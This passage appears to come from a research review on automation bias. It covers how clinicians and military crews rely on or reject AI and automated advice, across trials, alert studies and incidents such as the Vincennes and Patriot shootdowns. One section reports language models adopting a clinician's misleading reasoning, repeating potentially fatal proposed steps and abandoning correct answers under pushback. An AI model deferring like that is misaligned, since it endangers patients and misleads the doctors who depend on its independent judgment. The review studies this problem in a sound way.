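Another limitation, noted in Diagnostic Imaging, is that the radiologists never rated the mammograms without the AI. Some of the 12 may have been hard enough to misjudge anyway. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment that did make this comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, with and without AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced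 readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. The numbers are small, but they suggest that false alarms sway inexperienced readers and that experience can protect against this.

Like much of the AI used in laboratory studies, the simulated system was wrong unusually often, on 30% of the last 40 mammograms. Its mistakes may also have been unlike those of a real system. A real system's mistakes may occur mostly on ambiguous images, where doctors most need help, or may be obvious enough for anyone to spot.

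Doctors also find fewer cancers when the AI overlooks them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly reported nothing suspicious. Readers looked at these cases less often and for less time, so the AI's error seems to have affected their attention as well as their conclusions.

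### Explanations of a biased model

Showing doctors what an AI's answer was based on might help them notice when that basis was wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, each with symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Two cases without AI gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. Participants then saw AI predictions for six more cases, three from an ordinary model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately given a systematic bias. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations showing what the model was responding to in the X-ray.

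| | Change in accuracy with the ordinary model | Change in accuracy with the biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | +2.9 percentage points | −11.3 points |
| Predictions with explanations | +4.4 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered only about two points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Yet participants could have recognized the bias from the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Participants may have overlooked the highlighting, misunderstood it, or noticed the problem and followed the AI anyway.

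Without explanations, each biased prediction lowered accuracy about four times as much as an ordinary one raised it. Such an AI would therefore help overall as long as fewer than about a fifth of its predictions were biased. But a bias can affect the same kind of patient every time, so a hospital's overall accuracy could rise while its diagnoses of very old patients got worse.

People notice when an AI performs badly over a series of cases. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, gave radiographers and radiography students feedback from an AI that was right on 12 of 21 sets of X-rays. Their trust in the AI fell during the experiment, but its wrong feedback still made them less accurate, so trusting it less overall did not help them identify which answers to doubt.

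### Doctors who keep their own answer

The 223 dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment made the opposite mistake and rarely corrected themselves when the AI was right. Each rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the dermatologist switched to a correct answer in only 139 (10%). The physicians in the CORA experiment corrected themselves in 64% of such cases.

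Wrong advice had limited influence too, overturning 82 of 569 correct answers (14%). The dermatologists' accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, when they could have reached 79% by copying the AI. The scoring partly explains the small gain, because ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" after the AI correctly called a lesion malignant got no credit. But the average weight on advice was only about 0.1, so most of the dermatologists had hardly changed their ratings.

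More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI less, although they were hardly more accurate than their junior colleagues. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists also gave an AI's predictions too little weight. Doctors seldom see their own accuracy as a percentage, and they may overestimate it and so be unimpressed by an AI that is 80% accurate.

Doctors may accept advice more readily when it requires less of them. In Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca's *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), 231 physicians working in Turkish emergency departments examined X-rays for a collapsed lung. In 339 of the subtle cases, a physician first saw no collapse. After the AI marked one, the physician chose to order a CT scan in 211 of these cases (62%). Ordering another test is a smaller commitment than changing a diagnosis, and a needless scan does much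 less harm than sending home a patient with a collapsed lung. The other 128 cases may not all have been rejections, because a physician could have believed the AI and seen no need for a scan. The AI was always right, so the experiment can't show whether the same physicians would have resisted a false alarm.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Intensive-care doctors have done better at separating good advice from bad. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) brought 38 of them into a mock ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A screen then showed doses supposedly recommended by an AI. Four recommendations were safe, and two were extreme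 overdoses or underdoses. Like a driver whose car has begun a manoeuvre, the doctors had to say whether they would stop each recommendation if it were about to reach the patient automatically.

The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.5, compared with just under 1 for the nurses and physicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment. If asking for a senior colleague's opinion counts as catching the error, the doctors caught 92% of the unsafe recommendations. Junior doctors asked for a senior opinion far more often than senior doctors did (70% against 28%), and the two groups stopped or escalated about as many unsafe doses.

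Eye-tracking data from half of the doctors showed that they looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more than at safe ones, but did not look more at the AI's explanations or go back to the chart and monitor. They seem to have recognised the errors from the dose alone. That works for an extreme dose, but a moderately wrong one might look plausible until the doctor compares it with the patient's condition. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have inflated the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors stopped. The doctors were also under no time pressure.

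The 29% is hard to interpret as under-reliance. Nobody knows the ideal dose for an individual patient with sepsis, so a doctor could reasonably reject a safe recommendation because she preferred another safe dose.

Doctors can benefit from an AI even if they miss most of its mistakes, as long as it makes few. In Guo, Zhang and colleagues' *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, examined 658 cases both with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. With AI, their accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7% and their median time per case fell by 18%. They also agreed with one another much more often. This helps when the AI is right, but it could also mean that several pathologists make the same mistake, which a second opinion would then be less likely to catch. Overall accuracy doesn't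 show how they handled the AI's errors, because the gains from its correct predictions could outweigh any harm from its wrong ones.

### Breast screening in Germany and Sweden

Two large studies have followed radiologists using AI on real patients. The German one, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists between 2021 and 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and that they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests when using AI.

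These figures depend on a statistical adjustment. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each scan, and some used it for scans the AI had tagged as normal but switched to other software for the rest. Cancers were therefore more common among scans read without AI. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other adjustment methods, but a randomised trial would provide stronger evidence.

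PRAIM also recorded how radiologists responded to individual recommendations. If a radiologist had judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked. Accepting the alert therefore meant changing their mind. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (48%), and the accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although a second radiologist also read each scan and might have caught some of them.

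No one will know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to real cancers until the women's later screenings. Assuming again that a missed cancer is 100 times as bad as a needless recall, rejecting these alerts was the better policy only if fewer than about 12 of the women had cancer. Nearly one in five accepted alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, but the radiologists presumably accepted the more convincing ones.

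They could also overrule the AI when it tagged a scan as normal. In the AI group, 8,032 of the 154,891 scans tagged as normal still went to a conference of radiologists. These led to 1,905 recalls, but only 20 of the women had cancer. That is about 94 needless recalls for each cancer found, so overruling the AI was only just worthwhile at the assumed ratio of 100 to 1.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 30 seconds on untagged scans. They may have been sensibly saving time for difficult cases, or they may have been complacent, and reading times alone don't show which.

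The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the scans with scores up to 9, and two read the rest. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Radiologists using AI could see the score from the start but were told to reveal the AI's marks only at the end of their own reading. They were also told to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, so accepting the AI's recommendation was the default for those scans.

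Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the other group (5.0 per 1,000). The AI group had 83 more recalls, but only seven more among women without cancer. Radiologists in the AI group made 44% fewer readings.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found no sign that radiologists using AI had become careless with low-scoring scans. If they had, more women might have received a clear result and then developed symptoms of cancer before their next screening, even as overall detection rose. Doctors diagnosed 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without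 AI, a difference small enough to be chance. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of healthy women in both groups received a clear result.

MASAI's results look very different from those of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, in which wrong suggestions were common. In MASAI, radiologists also read each scan before seeing the AI's marks, and high-risk scans had a second reader. Because the trial tested its arrangements together, it can't show how much each one protected against automation bias.

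### Alerts that doctors override

Doctors reject many alerts about drugs and sepsis, sometimes with good reason. Most of the older drug alerts come from software that checks prescriptions against fixed rules, not from AI in the modern sense, but they provide the longest record of how doctors respond to automated warnings. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that prescribers had overridden 52.6% of 157,483 alerts. Reviewers judged about 53% of the overrides they checked to be appropriate.

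Prescribers overrode allergy warnings and warnings about drugs for patients with poor kidney function at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%. The reviewers considered 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. If the overrides they checked were typical, prescribers wrongly rejected about six in every 100 allergy warnings and 69 in every 100 kidney warnings.

Sepsis alerts use statistical or machine-learning models to estimate which patients are deteriorating. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites an independent test in which one model already used in hospitals scored 0.63 for distinguishing patients who developed sepsis from those who did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test, by Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), covered 38,455 hospital stays, and the model would have raised an alert in 18% of them. It missed about two-thirds of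 the patients who developed sepsis, and only about 12% of its alerts were for patients who had it.

Even those alerts could be worth following. By the threshold formula, a doctor should act on an alert with a 12% chance of being right if ignoring a true alert is more than about seven times as bad as responding to a false one. This condition is easy to meet when responding means a brief examination, but harder when it means giving strong antibiotics immediately.

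Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) studied doctors' responses to a different sepsis system, TREWS, which flagged 82% of sepsis cases. Doctors or other qualified clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Among patients with sepsis, the first antibiotic order came a median of 1.85 hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it, ignored it or confirmed it later. Henry and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians may still have confirmed the clearest cases fastest, so the alerts may not have caused the whole difference. The 38% confirmation rate also does not show how many rejections were mistakes.

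Clinicians are less likely to accept an alert when they receive many. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians' acceptance of reminders fell by 30% for each additional reminder during a patient's visit, and also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. But their response to a newly introduced alert did not steadily decline over time, which suggests that the cause was too many uninformative messages rather than boredom with alerts.

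### Colonoscopy without the AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen as the camera moves. In a randomised trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) investigated whether doctors who get used to AI assistance do worse without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. Among the 1,443 patients studied, the share in whom doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

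The study can't rule out causes other than AI for the drop in adenoma detection, because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had a heavier workload and less time for each examination. Sánchez concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then test both groups without AI.

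If the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have grown used to waiting for its marks and searched less actively without them. Three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma, so they may not have lost any skill. Their attention might recover after a few days without the AI, whereas lost skill would require retraining. In either case, patients would be at greatest risk when the system broke down or their doctor moved to a hospital without one.

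## How do doctors respond to diagnostic advice from language models?

Unlike mammography software, which marks a spot on an image, a language model can review a patient's whole history and reply with a list of possible diagnoses, reasons for each, and a plan for tests and treatment. A doctor who doubts the reply can ask follow-up questions. She also has more to accept or reject, because a single reply can contain a dozen recommendations, most of which are sound.

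Mistakes in such a reply are hard to see because a wrong diagnosis is worded as confidently as a right one, and a plan that omits an essential test looks as complete as one that includes it. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite an experiment in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors. In the CORA experiment, sources that seemed to support an answer had a similar effect.

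Many trials with doctors used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024 and has since replaced several times. Newer models make fewer mistakes. An early version of the NOHARM safety benchmark found 40.1 severe errors per 100 cases for GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, and 14.5 for GPT-5, according to PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors*. The older trials are therefore a poor guide to how often doctors receive wrong advice in late 2026, but they are more useful for studying how doctors respond to it.

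### Trained physicians and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. The physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside conventional references.

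One group of physicians could see GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult the AI. Three reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

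| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, physicians' reasoning scores on those cases were about 28 points lower, and the accuracy of their first choice was about 37 points lower.

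Twenty hours of training did not make the physicians immune to bad advice. The training may still have helped, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained group. It also had no group working without AI. On the three altered cases, the first group received correct advice and the second received wrong advice, so part of the gap between them may exist because correct advice helped the first group, not because wrong advice harmed the second.

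*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports another experiment with planted errors, in which 72 trained physicians used ChatGPT-5.1, a much newer model though no longer a leading one. Physicians who saw accuracy ratings with the recommendations scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, which suggests that training had left room for improvement.

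### Revising an answer after seeing the model's

Doctors often change their minds when a model disagrees with them. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues showed 50 American physicians a video of an actor describing breathlessness and an odd tiredness after a walk. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after receiving advice from GPT-4. The advice was a prepared reply for two of the questions, and the physicians could chat with the model for the other two.

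Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. Much of the gain came from the first question, which only 12% of the physicians initially answered correctly. The right answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, but 62% at first chose low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two or three days.

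GPT-4 had an advantage on this case because the researchers described a subtle abnormality on a heart tracing to it in words, while the physicians had to spot it themselves. Goh and colleagues doubt that this explains the improvement, because the patient's risk category would have been the same without the abnormality. But they used only one case, and no group reconsidered its answers without advice. The experiment was also a weak test of whether physicians resist bad advice, because the advice was generally good.

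When Goh and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same case again in May 2024, it sometimes wrongly recommended the stress test. That advice could have confirmed the mistake of a physician who was already inclined to order the test.

### A voice assistant that sometimes stayed hidden

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) separates reliance on an AI from mere agreement with it. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses while the doctor was still asking questions. In the other 120, the assistant also ran, but the doctor couldn't see its output.

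The assistant used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both far behind the leading models when the study appeared in September 2026. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that made the assistant.

With the assistant visible, doctors included a correct diagnosis among their top three in an estimated 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. The table shows how often their first diagnosis matched the assistant's top-ranked one. It is based on the assumption that the assistant's suggestion was right unless the researchers classified it as wrong.

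| | Suggestion hidden | Suggestion visible |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right: doctor's first diagnosis matched | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Assistant wrong: doctor's first diagnosis matched | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Doctors who saw the assistant's wrong suggestions agreed with them 57% of the time, while doctors who never saw them made the same mistakes 40% of the time, presumably because the cases were misleading to doctors and assistant alike. Showing a suggestion raised agreement by about 17 points when it was wrong and 18 when it was right, so the doctors moved towards the assistant's answer without becoming noticeably better at telling its good suggestions from its bad ones. With so few consultations, the increase for wrong suggestions could be due to chance, as its adjusted 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.7 points to a rise of 36.8.

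The assistant raised accuracy by an estimated 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by about 8 on the easiest. That contrast is probably exaggerated, because the researchers defined a hard case as one that doctors often got wrong without help. Some of those doctors were unlucky, and a different group would have done better on the same case even without the assistant. The overall benefit may be exaggerated too, because the doctors could not look anything up, whereas in an ordinary clinic they could.

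### When the doctor steers the model

Doctors who consult a language model often tell it what they suspect. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how this changes the model's reply. The researchers gave 61 difficult published cases to 21 versions of eight models, with some models run at several reasoning settings. Each version analysed each case first without a clinician's input, then with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

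When the clinician's reasoning was expert, the share of replies that included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Everett and colleagues' trial compared having the doctor or the AI give the first opinion. On data from that trial, GPT-4o shifted even more, with the share of replies containing at least three shared diagnoses rising from 8.3% to 79.4%.

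The researchers also gave the models misleading reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis and proposed some harmful next steps. The models then included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the proposed steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. The newest models in the study date from late 2025. Later models may be harder to mislead, but the difference between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro shows that a doctor can't assume this of her hospital's model.

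A model's agreement is therefore weaker evidence if the doctor has already stated her view. Let p be her confidence in her diagnosis, a the probability that the model agrees if she is right, and b the probability that it agrees if she is wrong. After it agrees, her confidence should be

p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor is 60% sure of a diagnosis. If she asks the model without stating her suspicion, and it names her diagnosis 80% of the time when she is right and 20% when she is wrong, its agreement should raise her confidence to 86%. If she states her suspicion first, and the model agrees 95% of the time when she is right and 70% when she is wrong, its agreement should raise her confidence only to 67%. Disagreement becomes more informative because it is rarer, and should lower her confidence to 20%, compared with 27% if she had not stated her suspicion.

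Asking a follow-up question is also a less reliable check than it seems, because a doctor who objects to a correct answer may lead the model to change it. Lopez and colleagues found that some models readily changed their answers in such exchanges while others kept them, and that misleading arguments could change the answers of even otherwise resistant models.

### Good advice left out of the plan

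*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examined language models' advice and then what doctors took from it. Its benchmark consists of 100 cases based on real requests in which generalists at Stanford asked specialists for help. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do.

In the current version, the AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than four-fifths of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. A doctor can check every statement in a reply and still miss an omission, because she has to think of the missing test herself.

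In April 2026, 101 American generalists each wrote plans for six of the cases. They used conventional references for two, had access to GPT-5.4 for two, and could use any resource for the other two. GPT-5.4 was then the strongest model on the benchmark when given similar instructions. This study is therefore more relevant to current systems than studies that used GPT-4o, although OpenAI has since released several newer models.

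Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still below leading models working alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) had already found that physicians using GPT-4 scored below GPT-4 alone. Some physicians never used the AI they were offered. Those who chatted with GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. Adding all of its recommendations to their own would have produced plans that scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's, evidently because each included things the other missed.

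Some of this is under-reliance, but some recommendations were missing for other reasons. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a generalist may not consider part of the question. The grader, a language model, also tended to mark an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Some of the researchers, including Wu, have consulted for Google DeepMind, whose models are in the benchmark.

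Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, found a similar shortfall among 250 physicians who planned treatment with and without MedGPT Clinical Explorer, a specialised system built on a medical language model. Their plans averaged 53.4 points out of 100 without help and 66.3 with it, but the system's own plans scored 19 points higher than the assisted physicians' plans. The score measured how many of an expert panel's requirements a plan met, which favours a system designed to set out options and conditions thoroughly. Several of the authors work for Medlinker, the company behind the system.

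### Warnings in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested AI Consult, a language model assistant that gave advice unprompted, whereas physicians in *NOHARM* had to ask for it. The study randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi to use the clinics' record system with or without the assistant. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors in Kenya. AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, so it too was several generations behind the models of late 2026.

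As an officer typed notes, the assistant checked them and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice. Red meant a critical concern. The software let the officer follow all, part or none of the advice.

A panel of family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' decision unjustified in 716 cases.

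Those totals allow a rough estimate of under-reliance. In the panel's view, officers ignored good advice or followed only part of it without adequate reason in at least 439 of the 1,000 cases. This minimum assumes that all 82 pieces of neutral or unsafe advice and all 195 cases of full compliance were among the unjustified decisions. The officers may sometimes have had reasons that did not appear in the notes, such as a patient who could not afford a test.

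Patients did about equally well in both groups. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms, although reviewers attributed no death or hospital admission to the assistant.

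In a review of 2,000 visits, officers who had the assistant were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Better plans may have had little effect on the main result because so few treatments failed in either group, or because two weeks is too short for the benefits to appear. The ignored warnings may also have contributed, but the trial did not test whether patients would have done better if officers had followed more of them.

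## What do experiments and older incidents show about military operators?

Military crews used automated classification decades before AI systems began nominating targets in Gaza and Iran. Two of their best-documented failures were opposite errors. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* disregarded accurate data from their own ship and shot down an Iranian airliner. In 2003 the crews of American Patriot missile batteries acted on wrong classifications and shot down two friendly jets. Neither system was AI in the modern sense, but the crews had to decide whether to rely on its output, much as an officer does with a nominated target.

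### The *Vincennes* and the airliner

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and guides missiles towards them. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off towards it from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with military aircraft. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. The missiles killed 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

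The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew reported at the time or remembered afterwards.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Recorded data | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 6,160 feet; no military identification code | A military code; "possible F-14" |
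| About 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | Several people thought it was descending |
| 15 | 11,000 feet | One operator recalled 7,700 feet |
| 12 to 10 | 12,370 to 12,950 feet, climbing, about 380 knots | One operator recalled 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |

The mistaken identification probably began with a real signal. Warships query aircraft by radio with a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), and only military aircraft use some of the reply codes. The airliner never sent a military code. But the IFF equipment did not follow a moving aircraft automatically, so it kept monitoring the area near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The sailor checking the airliner's identity saw a military code, perhaps from a warplane on the ground, and announced a possible F-14 fighter.

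The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The investigators suggested that the officer relaying them had confused the aircraft's distance with its altitude. They also thought he had unconsciously distorted the data to fit his belief that it was an F-14, and they called this "scenario fulfillment". Another sailor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. One officer jumped up and told the captain that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

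Aegis was never meant to identify types of aircraft, as Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review of the investigation. It supplied the altitude, speed and codes, and the crew had to work out the rest. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what it could do when they write, in their CSET study, that it correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. The investigators also did not find that the crew distrusted Aegis. The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so anyone who wanted to check a spoken report had to look it up on a smaller display. The crew under-relied on accurate data, but apparently because of stress, a misattributed signal and an awkward display rather than algorithm aversion.

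The investigators concluded that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had used only the system's data. Crowe doubted that the false report of a descent was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still flying straight at the ship during a battle and ignoring radio warnings. He also told reporters that the captain never received clear evidence that the aircraft had not come to join the fight. By that reasoning, the crew would treat the aircraft as hostile unless someone noticed the accurate data and spoke up in time. Both the chief investigator and Crowe were admirals judging a fellow naval officer, and neither found him culpable.

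### Patriot crews and two friendly jets

Patriot is a ground-based army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado appeared to be heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent it an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

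The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the battery's crew had followed the rules of engagement. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were broad enough for a descending jet to meet them. The Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because it lost power, and the airmen did not know. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had limited information about the air traffic around them. Their only independent check, the IFF query, seemed to confirm the software's mistaken classification.

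The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but the Army's training discouraged waiting. The Ministry of Defence says that the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and that this crew's training had not focused on spotting false alarms. An operator who can neither confirm nor refute a recommendation may still be able to delay, which is worthwhile if the evidence will improve before the danger arrives.

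On 2 April two Patriot batteries mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, and the jet's pilot died. Soldiers also violated launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the public summary of the investigation omitted how they did so and why the batteries misidentified the jet. It is therefore unclear whether anyone at the batteries questioned the classification. The military took more than 20 months to release the summary, Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*.

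The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system worked largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software, an arrangement suited to heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions.

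As with collision warnings on the road, most alarms can be false in those conditions even if the software is very accurate. The board estimated that a battery could have observed a friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million such occasions, and the software mistook the aircraft for a missile on one in 100,000 of them (an invented rate), it would raise 20 false alarms, compared with nine real attacks.

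The board still considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, so trusting the software worked well for the crews' main task. The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new displays, software and training. It also wanted the military to fix IFF, which had performed poorly in exercises for years.

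### A false warning of nuclear war

An operator can be right to reject a warning without being able to prove it false. In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) recounts how a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported the launch of a US nuclear missile just after midnight on 26 September 1983. Oko went on to report five missiles in all. Soviet forces were already on alert, having shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the warning was a false alarm.

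Petrov doubted the warning partly on instinct, but also because he expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles and because ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Even if he had thought the warning equally likely to be true or false, the threshold formula would have favoured rejecting it, as long as mistakenly helping to start a nuclear war was worse than delaying the response to a small attack. The *Vincennes* crew also had reasons to doubt what they believed, but they thought their ship was minutes from being hit.

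### Army and Navy approaches to similar machines

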